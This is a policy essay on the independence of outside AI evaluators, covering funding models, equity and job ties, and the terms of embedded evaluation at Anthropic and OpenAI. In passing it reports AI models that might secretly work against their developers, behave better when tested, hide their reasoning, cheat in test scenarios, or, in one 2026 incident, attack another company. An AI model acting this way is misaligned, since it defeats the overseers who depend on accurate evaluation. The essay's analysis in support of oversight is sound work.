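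These terms rule out the crudest arrangement, a bonus for a clean result, but they do little to stop testers from wanting to please a developer to win repeat business. A developer that dislikes SecureBio's report can comply fully with the contract and still hire a different tester before the next release.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would go further by making disclosure of financial ties compulsory and standardising the terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. Standard terms would stop a developer from choosing the tester that accepts the least access or the shortest deadline, but the developer could still choose the most lenient one. Perhaps for that reason, Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

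### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the testers. Each company might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI. On their 2025 figures, that is $10 million to $50 million per company, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. A tester that worked with a single developer would have to move on after a set period.

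They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, bring the founding members together and provide the first money. The Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* cautiously describes outside assessment as something its members use "where appropriate". A company that can leave the fund, or decide that a test isn't appropriate, can still punish a harsh report. This would hurt the whole fund instead of one testing firm, so the fund's managers might learn to avoid conflict with the companies on behalf of every tester they hire.

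Kalkar and colleagues would make payment a legal duty. They would also separate the body that licenses testers from a fund administrator, which would collect the fees, assign the work and pay for it. The administrator would sit under the licensing body but have its own governance, with no role for the companies or the testers.

In Marta's case the plan would work roughly as follows. The developer pays its fee, which depends on the amount and difficulty of the testing its models need. The administrator announces the job. Marta's firm and its competitors each propose what they would test and how, and a committee whose members serve fixed terms compares the proposals. The committee looks first at expertise, staffing and security, and compares prices only among the proposals that pass. The developer can object that a firm has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a necessary skill, but it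 cannot choose a replacement.

The fund then pays Marta's firm as it completes agreed stages of the work, provided that qualified people did the testing and either followed the plan or justified their departures from it. Departures are allowed because red-teamers change their approach according to what they find. The firm earns nothing extra for a favourable report or for a longer list of failures, since a bonus per failure would reward padding. In Gujarat, by contrast, the bonus rewarded accuracy, which the colleges could measure. The findings go to both the licensing body and the developer. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original testers can veto.

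This proposal comes closer than the other AI proposals to the terms that worked in Gujarat. It removes most of the reward for lenient findings and makes detection more likely. Kalkar and colleagues support it with examples from other industries, but these match the proposal only loosely. The PCAOB collects compulsory fees from companies, but the money pays for supervising auditors, and the companies still hire the auditors themselves. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their clinical trials since 1992, but the reviewers work for a government agency. The closest match is in Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority can appoint a "skilled person" to review a financial firm at that firm's expense, although in some cases the firm makes the appointment.

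Meta's Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals of the company's decisions on their posts, shows how much independence a company can voluntarily give outside reviewers. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board's first six years and cannot take it back. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts. But the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

A common fund would also have great power over testers, because if they all got most of their work from one committee, they would all have a reason to please it. Kalkar and colleagues propose rotating assignments among qualified firms, publishing the rules, having outsiders audit the accounts each year and giving a publicly accountable body the final say on the budget. They acknowledge that many of the bodies in their plan do not exist yet.

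Some of these reformers have a stake in what they propose. Four members of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation wrote the Kalkar paper, and the many co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which assess AI models. More compulsory testing, or more money for it, could benefit their employers. Their arguments may still be right, but lawmakers who set the fee should also hear from people who would not receive any of it.

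### Donors and free access

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, has not accepted funding from AI companies. It relies on donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put its share of one philanthropic initiative's funding at about $17 million. METR's *Updates* report commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than Koivula and Tlaie expected from even the largest contributor to their fund. Donations can therefore pay for serious testing, at least at one well-known organisation, but Koivula and Tlaie doubt that they could support a whole industry of testers, because philanthropy is unpredictable.

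Donors also have preferences about what testers find. A donor who fears a catastrophe may welcome an alarming report, and one who has invested in AI may prefer a reassuring one. In the formula, *V* becomes the next grant, and *d* becomes how much a welcome report raises the chance of getting it.

METR's answer in *Why donate?* is to rely on a wide range of independent donors. If no single donor provides much of the budget, losing one does little harm. This works less well if the donors think alike, because fifty people who all worry about losing control of AI may push in the same direction as one. METR names many of its donors, including foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute, but its public list gives no amounts. For a verdict on one company's model, donor money still seems the lesser problem, since few donors stand to lose anything if that model does badly.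 The donors' opinions could matter more for broader questions, such as how dangerous AI is.

METR has also become stricter about whose money it takes. An earlier fundraising post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, said METR might accept donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of METR's funding. METR now refuses donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. This can make recruiting harder, since the post said that METR competes with those companies for the same researchers and that its recruiting depended partly on fundraising.

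Even without payment, some dependence on the companies remains. METR uses a significant amount of free access to their models. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this influenced the design of the pilot, for example by offering participants a "silent exit option". A developer can decline to renew access, just as it can decline to renew a contract. A common fund would not solve this unless the law also required developers to give the assigned tester access.

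### Business ties between testers and developers

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic then joined with the consultancy Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice. Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner and helps other companies adopt Claude. A report that Claude was unsafe could cost Accenture sales to those companies, which makes *V* much larger than the fee for any evaluation. A rule copied word for word from Sarbanes-Oxley might not cover this conflict, because it would restrict what Accenture sells to Anthropic, not its sales of Anthropic's product to others. Disclosure would achieve little, since the partnership is already public. Under the plan of Kalkar and colleagues, the committee would have to weigh the partnership as a conflict of interest before assigning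 Accenture a test of Claude.

Apollo Research could instead be tempted to make its reports too harsh. It tests models for deceptive behaviour and also sells a product for monitoring AI agents, so reports that agents misbehave when nobody is watching could help sell that product. If a developer it tests buys the product, Apollo also has a reason to be lenient, to keep the customer happy. The two pressures won't necessarily cancel out. A ban on selling products to companies under test would remove the second pressure but not the first, because other companies could still read the reports and buy the product.

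Share ownership ties a tester to a developer for longer than a contract does. Anthropic invested in the 2025 funding round of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. A minority investor doesn't necessarily control the company, so Goodfire could assess Claude and still satisfy a rule like SecureBio's against control by developers. But it would be assessing a shareholder's model, and if it assessed a competitor's model, Anthropic might gain from a bad result. Shares held by individual testers raise similar problems on a smaller scale.

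A developer can also buy the tester, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it agreed to acquire Promptfoo, whose software helps companies test their own AI applications for weaknesses. After the acquisition, any test of an OpenAI model by Promptfoo's staff is first-party testing, even if the report carries Promptfoo's name. The deal also affects customers who use the software to compare models from several developers, because one of those developers now owns it. Rules about fees don't cover this problem, because these customers choose and pay for their own tests.

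The clearest failure of disclosure concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI published in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced a record score on it for its model o3. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, because its contract had prevented it from saying so earlier. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but people who read about the score on the day it was announced had no reason to ask whether the model had been trained on the problems.

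With disclosure on the first day, those readers would have known to be careful, but not whether the score was sound. SecureBio's practice is more useful for checking that. It keeps one set of test questions entirely to itself, regularly compares models' results on that set with their results on the rest, and doesn't give companies the solutions to its private questions. Epoch AI did hold back some problems from OpenAI, and a much lower score on those than on the rest would have been a warning sign.

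## Equity, careers and friendships among testers and reviewers

Even if a common fund assigned Marta's firm to the job and paid it a flat fee, so that it gained nothing from a mild report, Marta might still own shares in the developer, have a job interview there next month, or be married to one of its engineers. Rules about how her firm is paid don't affect these ties, which she would still have at any other firm.

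### Shares

If a tester earns $150,000 a year and holds $600,000 in the developer's shares, a report that lowers the share price by 5% costs her $30,000, more than two months' pay. This gives her a reason to soften the report, while shares in a competitor would give her a reason to make it harsh. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in equity, so former employees, who know best how a developer works, may also have the largest financial stake in it.

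AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, requires people to recuse themselves from the work if they or their close family hold equity in the company under test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists holding no equity in the company among the conditions for independence. Brundage and colleagues propose a weaker rule that bars lead auditors from holding equity but only requires the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

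The weakness is that junior testers also make decisions that affect the result. They choose what to try next and when to give up, and the lead auditor can't review an attack that nobody attempted. Disclosure leaves the shareholder in place, and readers have to correct for a bias whose size they don't know. But the weaker rule excludes fewer people from a small field. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent challenges is for audit providers to grow quickly without losing quality. They suggest that an organisation subcontract or join a consortium if it lacks the expertise. A shareholder with rare knowledge could also explain a technical point to the team without testing or grading anything.

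Conflict-of-interest rules can define family too narrowly. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, invents a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and starts an organisation that evaluates it. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at the company at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this, since the family rule covers only spouses, partners and dependants. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts would still require the founder to mention his sister, but a dishonest founder could leave her out and answer every specific question truthfully.

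Testers helped write these rules. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, which evaluates AI models, founded and chairs the forum that issued AEF-1 in December 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to the standard. These testers know the work, but the rules they write also apply to them. Bak-Coleman complains that the document, at about 19 pages, does not draw on the large literature about conflicts of interest in other fields. Nearly all of its 39 references concern AI, and about a third are to its authors' own work.

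### Past jobs and job offers

Evaluators using AEF-1's checklist state whether anyone on their team "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. This wording does not cover a team member who has just left the developer or is about to start there.

Bak-Coleman found three examples of potential conflicts of interest. One of the evaluators behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosure of the talks, which went beyond what that question required. Another researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and was credited in its Frontier Risk Report, which covers OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention the earlier job. A third consulted for OpenAI on whether AI can persuade people and contributed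 to the safety document for its model GPT-4o, then co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for Transluce. Bak-Coleman offers no evidence that any of the three softened a finding.

A past job at the developer can bias a tester in either direction, depending on whether she left on good terms. She may also be judging safeguards she helped build. The effect of hoping for a job there is easier to predict, because it works like the repeat contract that tempted Marta's firm, except that the reward goes to the tester herself. A mild report could get her a better salary while damaging her current employer's reputation.

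Conflict-of-interest rules in other fields cover a longer period. Bak-Coleman notes that the scientific journal *PNAS* treats a competing interest as relevant if it occurred in the 48 months before submission. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology also count ties to competitors of the company whose product is under discussion. Their guideline panel members with such ties may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

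These rules require disclosure or limit a person's role. A cooling-off period temporarily bars the person entirely. Brundage and colleagues want former employees to wait before auditing their old company, and auditors to wait before joining a company they have audited. The first wait gives loyalties time to fade, and the second makes a job offer less valuable as a reward for a mild report.

American accounting has a waiting period for auditors who take top jobs at the companies they audit. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. The penalty is unusual because the accounting firm loses the client, which gives it a reason to watch for auditors discussing jobs with the companies they audit.

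AI changes so quickly that a former employee who sits out twelve months may return with knowledge that is three models out of date. Testers might also refuse a job that bars them from joining the best-paid employers for a year, unless somebody pays them while they wait. A less burdensome rule would require testers to report job talks on the day they begin and leave the assessment at once. That rule would have covered the METR evaluator, but the assessment would have lost a trained person halfway through.

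### METR's friends at Anthropic

Friendships are harder to regulate because there is no contract or share certificate to check. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It has also said it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and credits METR with candour, but flatly concludes that it is not a meaningful check.

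Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had named METR as an example of an evaluator that could work inside AI companies, and had compared the arrangement to the supervisors inside banks. Gyges responded that an accountant would generally have a conflict if she had lived with or dated the people she audits, and that the managers who control her career would also have to be free of such ties. By that standard, Gyges writes, METR "would probably have to recuse itself".

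Gyges cites Holden Karnofsky as an example of ties at senior level. Karnofsky used to run Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR employees previously held prominent roles at Coefficient Giving. Gyges also objects to METR's free access to models and to the source of some of its grants, though these objections concern METR's finances more than friendships.

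The comparison with accountants is fair. American regulators treat a close friendship as a threat to an audit, even when nobody has bought shares or offered a job. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission over two of its partners. One had a romantic relationship with the chief accounting officer of a company she helped to audit, and the other had become too friendly with a client's finance chief.

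But a company that loses one big accounting firm can hire another, whereas few organisations could replace METR. According to Gyges, METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees. If only a few of them have friends at Anthropic, METR could assign others. But if METR's leaders have such ties, reassigning junior staff would solve little, because the leaders would still decide on promotions and approve the reports.

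The best reply to Gyges is METR's record of telling Anthropic things it presumably did not want to hear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models discussed was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined whether Claude might secretly work against the people using it, shows in more detail how METR treats Anthropic. METR sent the company a list of assumptions and asked whether it could confirm each one. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, in case those answers were misleading, but managed to interview only one. METR also asked for details about whether training had put pressure on the reasoning that the model writes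 out before answering, since such pressure could teach a model to hide its motives. Anthropic had called the amount negligible, and a reviewer who wanted to spare friends embarrassment could have accepted that answer. After METR's request, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the answer might be wrong and revised parts of its report.

The same review shows how informal contact can blur roles. A few METR staff had commented, as individuals, on earlier drafts before the official review began. METR was therefore reviewing a document that some of its staff had helped improve, though it disclosed this in a footnote.

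A good record isn't enough to dismiss the criticism, because outsiders see only the findings METR published. In a note to its Frontier Risk Report, METR says that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR connects these choices with its need for good working relationships, not with friendship, and it stands by its conclusions. Leaving out a weak claim is often good practice, but if friendship affected what METR's staff considered "solidly defensible", they might not notice.

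METR's defenders could also say that it never invited the comparison with auditors. In an older statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything, or to provide meaningful oversight. This defence was good when METR's tests were informal pilots, but it is weaker now that METR has employee-like access at Anthropic and publishes reviews of the company's risk reports. Gyges's comparison is still a stronger criticism of Amodei, who made the analogy with bank supervisors, than of METR.

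Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review it for conflicts of interest. For personal relationships, this seems better than a public register, since few people would list their former partners in one. Staff could tell the firm about their ties in confidence, and METR could publish who had recused themselves from which assessment and, in general terms, why.

A public register of shares and jobs is reasonable, and it could include more detail than scientific papers usually do. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), one author "declares an equity interest in Irregular", an AI security company, but the declaration does not give the interest's value. A useful register entry would give a range of values, the date, and any work from which the person stood aside.

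### Honest experts and what they know

Forensic science provides strong evidence that an expert can be honest and still biased. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. They told the examiners that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but asked them to ignore this and judge the prints alone. Only one examiner still called the prints a match, three said they did not match, and one could not decide.

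One experiment put people in a position somewhat like a hired tester's. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain offenders were. All of them worked from the same files, but some believed the prosecution had hired them and others believed the defence had. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations on some measures. This happened even though the experts used established scoring instruments and no repeat contract depended on their answers.

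Better incentives made the auditors in Gujarat much more accurate, but measuring chimney smoke requires less judgement than rating an offender or a jailbreak. A tester deciding whether a forged bank letter is "severe" may be influenced just by knowing whose model wrote it, and more so if her friends built the model.

Forensic laboratories can reduce this bias by keeping irrelevant information from the examiner. Similarly, one person could remove the developer's name from a transcript before another judges it. This wouldn't always work, since an experienced tester may recognise a model from its style. It also wouldn't reduce bias in the earlier choice of what to test.

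### When all the testers worry about the same things

Many AI testers share a view of which dangers matter. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that most members of the AI Evaluator Forum belong to a network that grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into preventing an AI catastrophe. Some people have held roles at more than one organisation. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, by a critic from within the community, similarly places METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute in a single social cluster of people worried about extinction.

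A tester should not have to stand aside because she thinks AI is dangerous. Her fear may make her less inclined to flatter a developer, and catastrophic risks do need specialists. But a group of testers who all share that view may overlook the same flaws. Suppose three teams each have a 40% chance of missing a certain flaw. If they miss things independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. If they share the same blind spot, the chance is still 40%, and the second and third teams increase confidence in the result without making the flaw more likely to be found.

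Evaluators who are too alike might test carefully whether a model helps with biological weapons but never try Marta's letters to elderly bank customers. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva warn that a badly built system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. They cite New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

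Testers also tend to come from similar places. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes the field as concentrated in well-resourced settings. It cites research by Reuel and others that found people from the Global South consistently under-represented among those who evaluate AI's effects on society. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts "unmatched diversity" as one of the main strengths of third-party evaluation, but outside evaluators provide that strength only if they differ from the developers and from one another.

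Kalkar and colleagues call the danger "ideological capture". They would let lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need testing, taking into account how severe the harm could be and whether it is reversible. Testers would apply those criteria but not decide which risks deserve regulation. This would prevent a small community from setting public priorities, though lawmakers can have the same blind spot. Kalkar and colleagues report that current American laws and bills on independent verification mostly frame safety in terms of catastrophe.

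*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, asks developers to admit several evaluation organisations with differing viewpoints and to let them report where their conclusions differ. Published disagreement would help outsiders tell whether the teams had judged independently. But if the developer picks the teams, it could choose ones that disagree about details and share every important assumption.

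### Gray Swan and OpenAI's board

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models and runs jailbreaking contests. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and has chaired its Safety and Security Committee, which reviews the safety of new models.

Suppose Gray Swan published a ranking of several developers' models by how often they cheated in a set of test scenarios, and an OpenAI model cheated least. Kolter would have ties to both companies, and the good score could reflect well on his committee.

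None of this would show that the ranking was biased, since the OpenAI model might cheat less than its rivals. Kolter's board seat is not evidence that he chose a scenario or saw a score before publication, and a director responsible for safety has good reasons to want bad news early.

Any bias could have arisen even if nobody altered a number and Gray Swan's staff believed they were being fair. People who know how OpenAI thinks about cheating might write scenarios similar to the ones OpenAI used in training. OpenAI's model would then do well on this test and perhaps less well on someone else's.

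A reader would first want to know what part Kolter played in choosing the scenarios, scoring the runs and approving the release. Under a rule like the cardiologists', he could comment on the method but would have no vote on the scenarios or the results. The ranking page could also state whether Gray Swan's founders own shares in any of the listed companies, and which of those companies pay Gray Swan.

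Such disclosures would help the reader judge how worried to be, but repeating the test would give better evidence. A group with no ties to the listed companies could write new scenarios, keep them from every developer and hide the models' names from whoever scores the runs. Kolter's board seat would hardly matter if the OpenAI model came first again by a similar margin. If its lead disappeared, the original choice of scenarios would be the first thing to examine, but the reader still would not know whether the tie to OpenAI had influenced that choice.

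## Outside testers inside AI companies and their right to publish

Anyone can pay to use a released AI model, so a group with no ties to the developers could repeat a public ranking. But the group could not test a model that a developer keeps for its own staff, or find out what happened during training, unless the developer gave it access. A developer that gives access will usually want a say in what the testers publish.

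If Marta had been an ordinary customer with no contract, she would have seen only the model's answers, and the company could not have removed anything from her report. If she had tested from inside the company, she could also have read the bug tracker and noticed that the engineer reran only Marta's ten attempts before closing the ticket. But the tracker is confidential, so if her agreement let the company remove confidential material, it could cut that finding and leave a sentence saying she had reviewed the repair process.

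### From customer account to company desk

Outside testers have one of roughly four levels of access. Testers with public access use the released product as customers do. Those with pre-release access get the finished model shortly before launch. Those with scoped internal access get an agreed list of unreleased models, records and people. Those with employee-like access can use the company's internal tools much as its staff do, and can follow up a suspicion without negotiating for each document.

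Until recently, outside testers often had access only to the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late and too shallow. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testers can't discover these by questioning the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

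Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the company Hugging Face. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it had something to gain. Its point about procedures is still hard to dispute, since Marta could not have learned about the closed ticket by typing prompts.

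Developers have their own reasons to let outside testers in. OpenAI has described outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation". Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the evidence to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. The public gets a judgement from someone who has seen the evidence, which is more useful than the company's own word but less useful than the full evidence would be.

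Deep access also makes a test harder to repeat. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If only six outside testers may see the data, other outside testers cannot check their conclusions.

### Two sets of terms

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges). The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

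Anthropic announced on 15 October that its placement of outside testers inside the company had begun with METR. EconoTimes reported that six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto publication, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

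OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and ask whether the company's safeguards would notice.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards. Within the agreed access it sets its own priorities.
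- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. The information on Apollo's terms comes partly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and partly from statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The four agreements differ, so the right-hand column of the table names the organisations when a term applies to only one or two of them.

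| Clause | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and a workspace | Selected models, records and people for each assessment |
| Scope | Safety practices, incidents, models and training, according to Amodei's promise | One agreed subject for each organisation |
| Editorial control | METR publishes its own risk assessments and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but may not publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |
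| Redaction | Anthropic may require it for certain sensitive material | OpenAI may ask for it to protect confidential information; Apollo and Transluce may say how it affected their conclusions |
| Delay | METR's November report came out a week after its access for that work ended | OpenAI reads Transluce's report in advance and may ask assessors to postpone publication |
| Ending | Ongoing, though Gyges says Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will | Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more access |

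Transluce says its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". Its staff will study at least one unreleased OpenAI model, but the report can cover only released models, so the public won't read about the most worrying result if it concerns the unreleased one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete version. Zico Kolter, co-founder of Gray Swan, another testing organisation, has chaired that committee, so he may see Transluce's full findings. He might reasonably stand aside from any decision about Transluce's future access.

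OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but OpenAI could still misuse the power to reject a tester known for harsh reports, unless it has to give its reasons to someone else. Transluce is better protected if OpenAI refuses it documents, because it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

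The loudest complaint was about access to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees "tell you what you're missing", but she thinks only two of the four organisations can really talk to them. If an employee without OpenAI's prior approval approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, she said.

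OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. Mowshowitz quotes a rule that Apollo may not publish information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

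Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it and the partners are credible, but he doesn't think it meets Altman's promise. He accepts that it may satisfy OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from the same month. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

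A limited first phase is easier to defend if a fuller one follows. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details. If OpenAI disliked the first report, it could therefore let talks about the second assessment drag on without having to cancel anything. Anthropic's arrangement has no such end date, so ending it would at least require a decision that people could see and ask about.

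### Five conditions from the evaluators

On 18 September, between the promises and the agreements, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluation. More than a hundred people signed it in a personal capacity, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They ask for at least five things:

1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. No AI company should own or govern them, they should have no other significant business with the company, and no payment should depend on what they find.
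2. A company should admit several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to reach the board without a filter and publish their evidence, subject only to redactions that have a time limit and protect certain critical interests: intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
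4. A company should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their money.
5. Evaluators should get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one talks with staff.

OpenAI does well on the second condition on this list: it has four organisations, while Anthropic has one at full depth. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce also partly meets the third, because Transluce can take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve it. OpenAI fails the fifth condition. Anthropic comes much closer on access, but its business partnership with Accenture is hard to reconcile with the first condition.

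Neither company limits redaction as tightly as the letter would. OpenAI's right to redact under the Transluce agreement covers "intellectual property and other non-public information", which includes almost everything an embedded evaluator is there to see. The extent of redaction therefore depends on the company's restraint, whereas the letter's list would require the company to say which interest a redaction protects. Apollo has won one useful limit, since OpenAI may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

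Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms that fell short of it, and it publicly disclosed the shortfall. Its acceptance of those terms shows how little bargaining power evaluators have while companies can choose whether to grant access. A tester who insists on all five conditions may end up with no access, and the company can invite someone else.

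Apollo considers it essential to have the right to describe the limits of its work, including the conditions it worked under and the questions it couldn't answer. It calls this "meta-transparency". A company can grant this right in a contract without giving up any secrets, which may be why both Apollo and Transluce obtained it. METR had a similar right in its work at Anthropic and used it in November.

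### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

In its report of 5 November 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build better models could advance faster than outsiders can follow. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. It received test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training, and time with researchers who could explain the numbers. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

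Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This redaction right was formally wider than the one Anthropic announced in October, two months after METR began the work, so the report is an imperfect test of the October terms. Anthropic left the main conclusions unchanged but removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

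METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material, and it disclosed both. A table in the report lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR says that the table and notes in the text describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. These descriptions were limited because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

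Readers can check quite a lot about the pace of progress. METR used a composite score that combines results from many benchmarks, and found that Anthropic's scores had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. METR also reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, most of which fit the data about equally well. The published graph includes models that Anthropic had not released, and readers have to trust those scores. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that the rate had hardly changed apart from one jump. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI.)

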